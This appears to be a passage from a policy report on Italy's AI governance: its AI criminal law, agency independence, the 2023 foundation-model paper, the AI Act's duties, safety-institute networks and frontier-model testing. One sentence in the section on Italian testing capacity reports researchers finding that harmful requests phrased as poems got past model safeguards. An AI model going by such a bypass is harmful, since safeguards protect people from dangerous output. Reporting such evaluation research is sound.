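The complaint about vagueness began before the government wrote article 437-bis. In *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, the criminal lawyer Lorenzo Picotti argued that parliament had let the government create new offences without clear guiding criteria. However, the mandate required a concrete danger, and it required the government to take account of how much control a person really had over the system. The final decree also gives people a list of duties to consult, because it confines the offence to high-risk systems.

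But the Act states many of those duties in general terms. It requires "appropriate" tools for human oversight, in proportion to the risk, and a fine for misjudging what is appropriate is easier to accept than a prison sentence. In the triage example, it is also unclear whether the hospital's director, the head of the emergency department or the manager who bought the software would be at fault. Picotti's criticism still has merit, and official guidance on what counts as enough oversight would address it better than another change to the criminal code.

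The objection about independence is the most important for AI safety. The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but ACN and AgID are government agencies, and the committee that coordinates them sits in the prime minister's office. The government can answer that independent bodies supervise finance and the uses most sensitive for civil rights, and that the law leaves the Garante's existing powers intact. Choosing ACN also has a practical advantage, because it already employs people who understand computer security, while a new authority would have taken years to build. When the Consiglio dei Ministri (2026) presented the drafts in *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026*, it argued more broadly that AI is a resource only if an "ethical and humanistic vision" governs it. That argument does not address a patient's concern about whether one arm of the state will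 investigate another vigorously enough.

The law also gives both agencies duties that are in tension with supervision. AgID has to promote AI as well as oversee the bodies that certify it. ACN has to promote AI in cybersecurity, and under article 23 it sends representatives to the governing bodies of the venture funds that invest the €1 billion. It could therefore inspect a company partly owned by a fund it helps to govern. The law forbids paying those representatives, but ACN would still have an interest in the company's success.

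## Italy's part in rules, testing and research for the most advanced models

Italy helped negotiate the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but the European Commission enforces them. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Italy wanted the EU to leave these models largely to codes of conduct.

### The joint paper of November 2023

Talks on the AI Act had stalled on 10 November 2023 over foundation models. The European Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the talks for the member states, wanted stricter duties for "high-impact" models. These duties included adversarial testing before release and external audits afterwards, according to Bareis (2023) in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*. France led the opposition, with support from Germany and Italy, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). The three governments then set out their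 alternative in a two-page paper, which a parliament official described to Euractiv as "a declaration of war". Reuters reported on the paper on 18 November.

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". On this view, the law should regulate a recruitment tool but not the language model inside it. The three governments also opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and wanted rules that would let European developers compete.

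Their "mandatory self-regulation" would have followed the G7's Hiroshima principles. Developers would have had to produce model cards, documents describing what a model can do and where its limits are. The cards would follow industry practice and include, for example, the model's size, intended use and adversarial test results. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report developers who broke the code of conduct. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the problem.

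Part of the motive was commercial. The Decoder reported that an earlier proposal would have bound only the largest providers, most of them American, and that the three governments worried customers would then trust smaller European companies less. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Inquirer Technology, 2023).

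The paper allowed for external checks and penalties, although Bareis objected that the plan had neither. However, the later sanctions would have covered only failures of transparency, so a developer that published an accurate card for a dangerous model would have complied. Bareis's stronger objection is that the plan would have moved the cost of compliance from a few large developers to the thousands of companies and public agencies that adapt their models. A small software company can test its own product, but it cannot see how the developer trained the underlying model or retrain that model to remove a dangerous ability.

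The distinction between technology and use is also poorly suited to the risks discussed at Bletchley. Someone who uses a general-purpose chatbot to plan a biological attack is not selling a product that a regulator could inspect. The developer is the only company that can prevent the misuse, and it has to do so in the model or the safeguards around it.

### Did the paper contradict the declaration?

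It did not contradict the wording of the declaration, which lets countries take different approaches and mentions codes of conduct as a possible subject of cooperation. Publishing adversarial test results would also have given the public some of the openness that the signatories encouraged.

The reasoning behind the two positions is harder to reconcile. The Bletchley signatories were worried about what the most capable models could do, including things their developers had not intended. Two weeks later, Italy signed a paper that placed the risk in the applications. Urso's speech at the summit makes the change more striking. He had called for binding rules on "complex systems" because they had surprised their own developers, which is a reason to regulate the technology itself and not only its applications.

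He may have seen no conflict. According to the Senato della Repubblica's transcript of his May 2024 hearing, he named Bletchley and a meeting in Rome with his French and German counterparts as the two key stages in the negotiations. He said both had helped shape the EU's approach to regulating companies.

### What the AI Act requires of these models

The three governments lost most of the argument. They had opposed a two-tier system for foundation models, and the final Act contains one.

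Under the lower tier, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of this. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must also:

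- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or take it off the market.

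Codes of conduct remain, but in a weaker role. Developers can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with their legal duties, which apply whether or not they sign.

Italy accepted the compromise, which the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed on 2 February 2024. In May, Urso told the Senate that the Act was a historic achievement, and in February 2025 he said that the EU had adopted it at Italy's instigation, according to Prima Pagina News' *Parigi* (2025). This is a generous account of Italy's role, at least for the rules on general-purpose models, which Italy had tried to soften.

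### From Seoul to the network of institutes

Italy made its next commitment on testing at the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to Bletchley, on 21 May 2024. Italy, nine other countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They said they might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and develop tests together. They also declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network for AI safety science. In a video message to the summit, published by the Italian government, Meloni spoke more about workers and the middle class than about testing, although she called for innovation, regulation and safety to go "hand in hand".

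The network began work in San Francisco that November without Italy. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only two of the eleven participants in the Seoul statement, Germany and Italy, are not on the list.

Italy had no safety institute, but that alone did not have to keep it out of the network, which was also open to "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety and evaluation. The government could have given the task to an existing agency. The Commission's seat gives Italy some indirect representation, but France has its own seat as well as a share in the EU's.

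In the members' first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, according to a November 2024 fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency, on the network's launch. A government that only receives other people's findings therefore needs someone who can tell whether a worrying score reflects the model or the test's setup.

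The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry's contributions came from the national science agency's data unit, a research institute, a security company and a university, not from a large national laboratory. Italy has organisations of all four kinds.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* lists the same ten members as at the launch, so Italy had still not joined a year later.

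### Who in Italy could test a frontier model

No Italian public body is known to have a programme, staff or budget for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. ACN has security specialists but no mandate or extra money for this work, and AgID deals with certification.

The research institutes that Urso described to the Senate do other work. AI4I, a foundation in Turin, helps industry adopt AI. The Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa had about €100 million a year, part of which Urso expected it to spend on basic AI research. The Cineca consortium runs Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna that European companies use to train AI. Urso told the senators that work on AI safety and rules had begun, and that attention should now turn to spreading the use of AI.

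Italian researchers test advanced models on their own initiative. In late 2025, a group linked to Sapienza University of Rome and the company DexAI tested 25 models and found that harmful requests written as poems often got past the models' safeguards. This work is useful and suggests that Italy has some of the necessary skills. But a university group that tests models already released cannot replace a public team with early access to new ones, secure facilities and a duty to warn ministers.

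Italy could create a small team without building a frontier model or matching Britain's institute. The team could start by examining how models behave in Italian, or how much they help with attacks on the systems that ACN already protects. Italy does not seem to have decided who should do this work.

Italy has done more for the International AI Safety Report, which began as the "State of the Science" report. Andrea Monti, a legal adviser to the government's digital undersecretary, represented Italy on the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. A seat on the panel lets a government comment on drafts and learn from the other members, but it requires little of the government and does not give Italy the ability to test models.

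### The orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's best-known actions against AI developers came from its data protection authority, the Garante, under EU privacy law. In March 2023, seven months before Bletchley, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The Garante fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI challenged the fine, and a court in Rome suspended it in March 2025. In January 2025 the Garante also ordered the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante had rejected the companies' argument that they did not operate in Italy and that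 EU law did not apply to them.

These orders show that an Italian authority can act quickly against a foreign developer, but they do not fulfil the testing pledge. The Garante examined whether companies had a right to use people's data, while a safety test measures what a model can do. A developer could train a model only on data it had a right to use and still produce one that helps people write malware. The Garante is also independent of the government that made the pledge, so ministers cannot tell it to test models for them and can hardly take credit for its decisions.

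### Italy's position on later texts

Since Bletchley, governments have negotiated texts ranging from a binding treaty to short political appeals. Italy's position on several of them is unconfirmed.

| Text | Main subject | Italy's position |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Took part in the leaders' meeting; named in the annexed Statement of Intent |
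| Council of Europe AI convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The EU has signed; a separate Italian signature is unconfirmed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Urso attended the summit; signature unconfirmed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | International cooperation on AI | Unconfirmed |
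| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Mandatory testing before release | Not on the launch list |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Common evaluation of frontier models | Not among the six countries that signed on 9 November |

The last two are closest in subject to the Bletchley testing statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene governments when models reach dangerous levels of capability. The leaders of Germany and Spain signed it, as did European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

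Italy did not sign at the launch, and neither did France, Britain or Japan. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that a missing signature does not mean opposition.

France then hosted the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the countries that signed that day. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. The Italian government has not backed this text, but the list of companies includes Domyn, an AI developer based in Milan. Both texts remain open, so Italy could still join.

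The government remains interested in international agreements on AI. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Meloni proposed global standards to protect work, privacy and human sovereignty, according to Euronews' *Meloni su intelligenza artificiale* (2026). In the same month, Italy signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity in Washington, as Michelin (2026) reported in *L'Italia firma la Joint statement on AI opportunity al vertice Pax Silica*. A foreign ministry official said Italy would join Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, Reuters reported in The Star's *Italy to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite Trump row* (2026). In 2026 Italy was readier to join agreements on securing AI supplies than agreements on model safety, although a country can want both.

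### Should Italy leave the testing to the EU?

There are good reasons to let the AI Office do most of this work. It has legal powers over developers that Italy lacks, and a company that could lose access to the whole EU market has more reason to cooperate than one dealing with an agency in Rome. Testing is also expensive, and few people can do it well. If 27 governments competed to hire those people, most would end up with weak teams, and developers would face 27 sets of similar questions.

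The Act also lets national authorities call on the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, possibly for a fee. If ACN were investigating a recruitment tool and could not get the information it needed about the model inside, it could ask the AI Office to obtain it.

But the AI Office tests models to enforce EU law, and Italy needs answers to other questions too. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. If a new model made it much easier to attack Italian hospitals or power stations, the government would have to decide within days what to protect first, using information it might not want to share with Brussels. It would need staff of its own who understood the model and could judge what the developer had told them.

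If Italy relied completely on the AI Office, it would also have little to contribute when governments compare methods, and little ability to notice the office's mistakes. France has accepted the same EU rules and still takes part in the network under its own name. It would be sensible for Italy to leave enforcement to the Commission and pay for a small team of its own, perhaps inside ACN, that could call on university researchers. The team would cost very little compared with the €1 billion that Law 132/2025 makes available for investment in technology companies.
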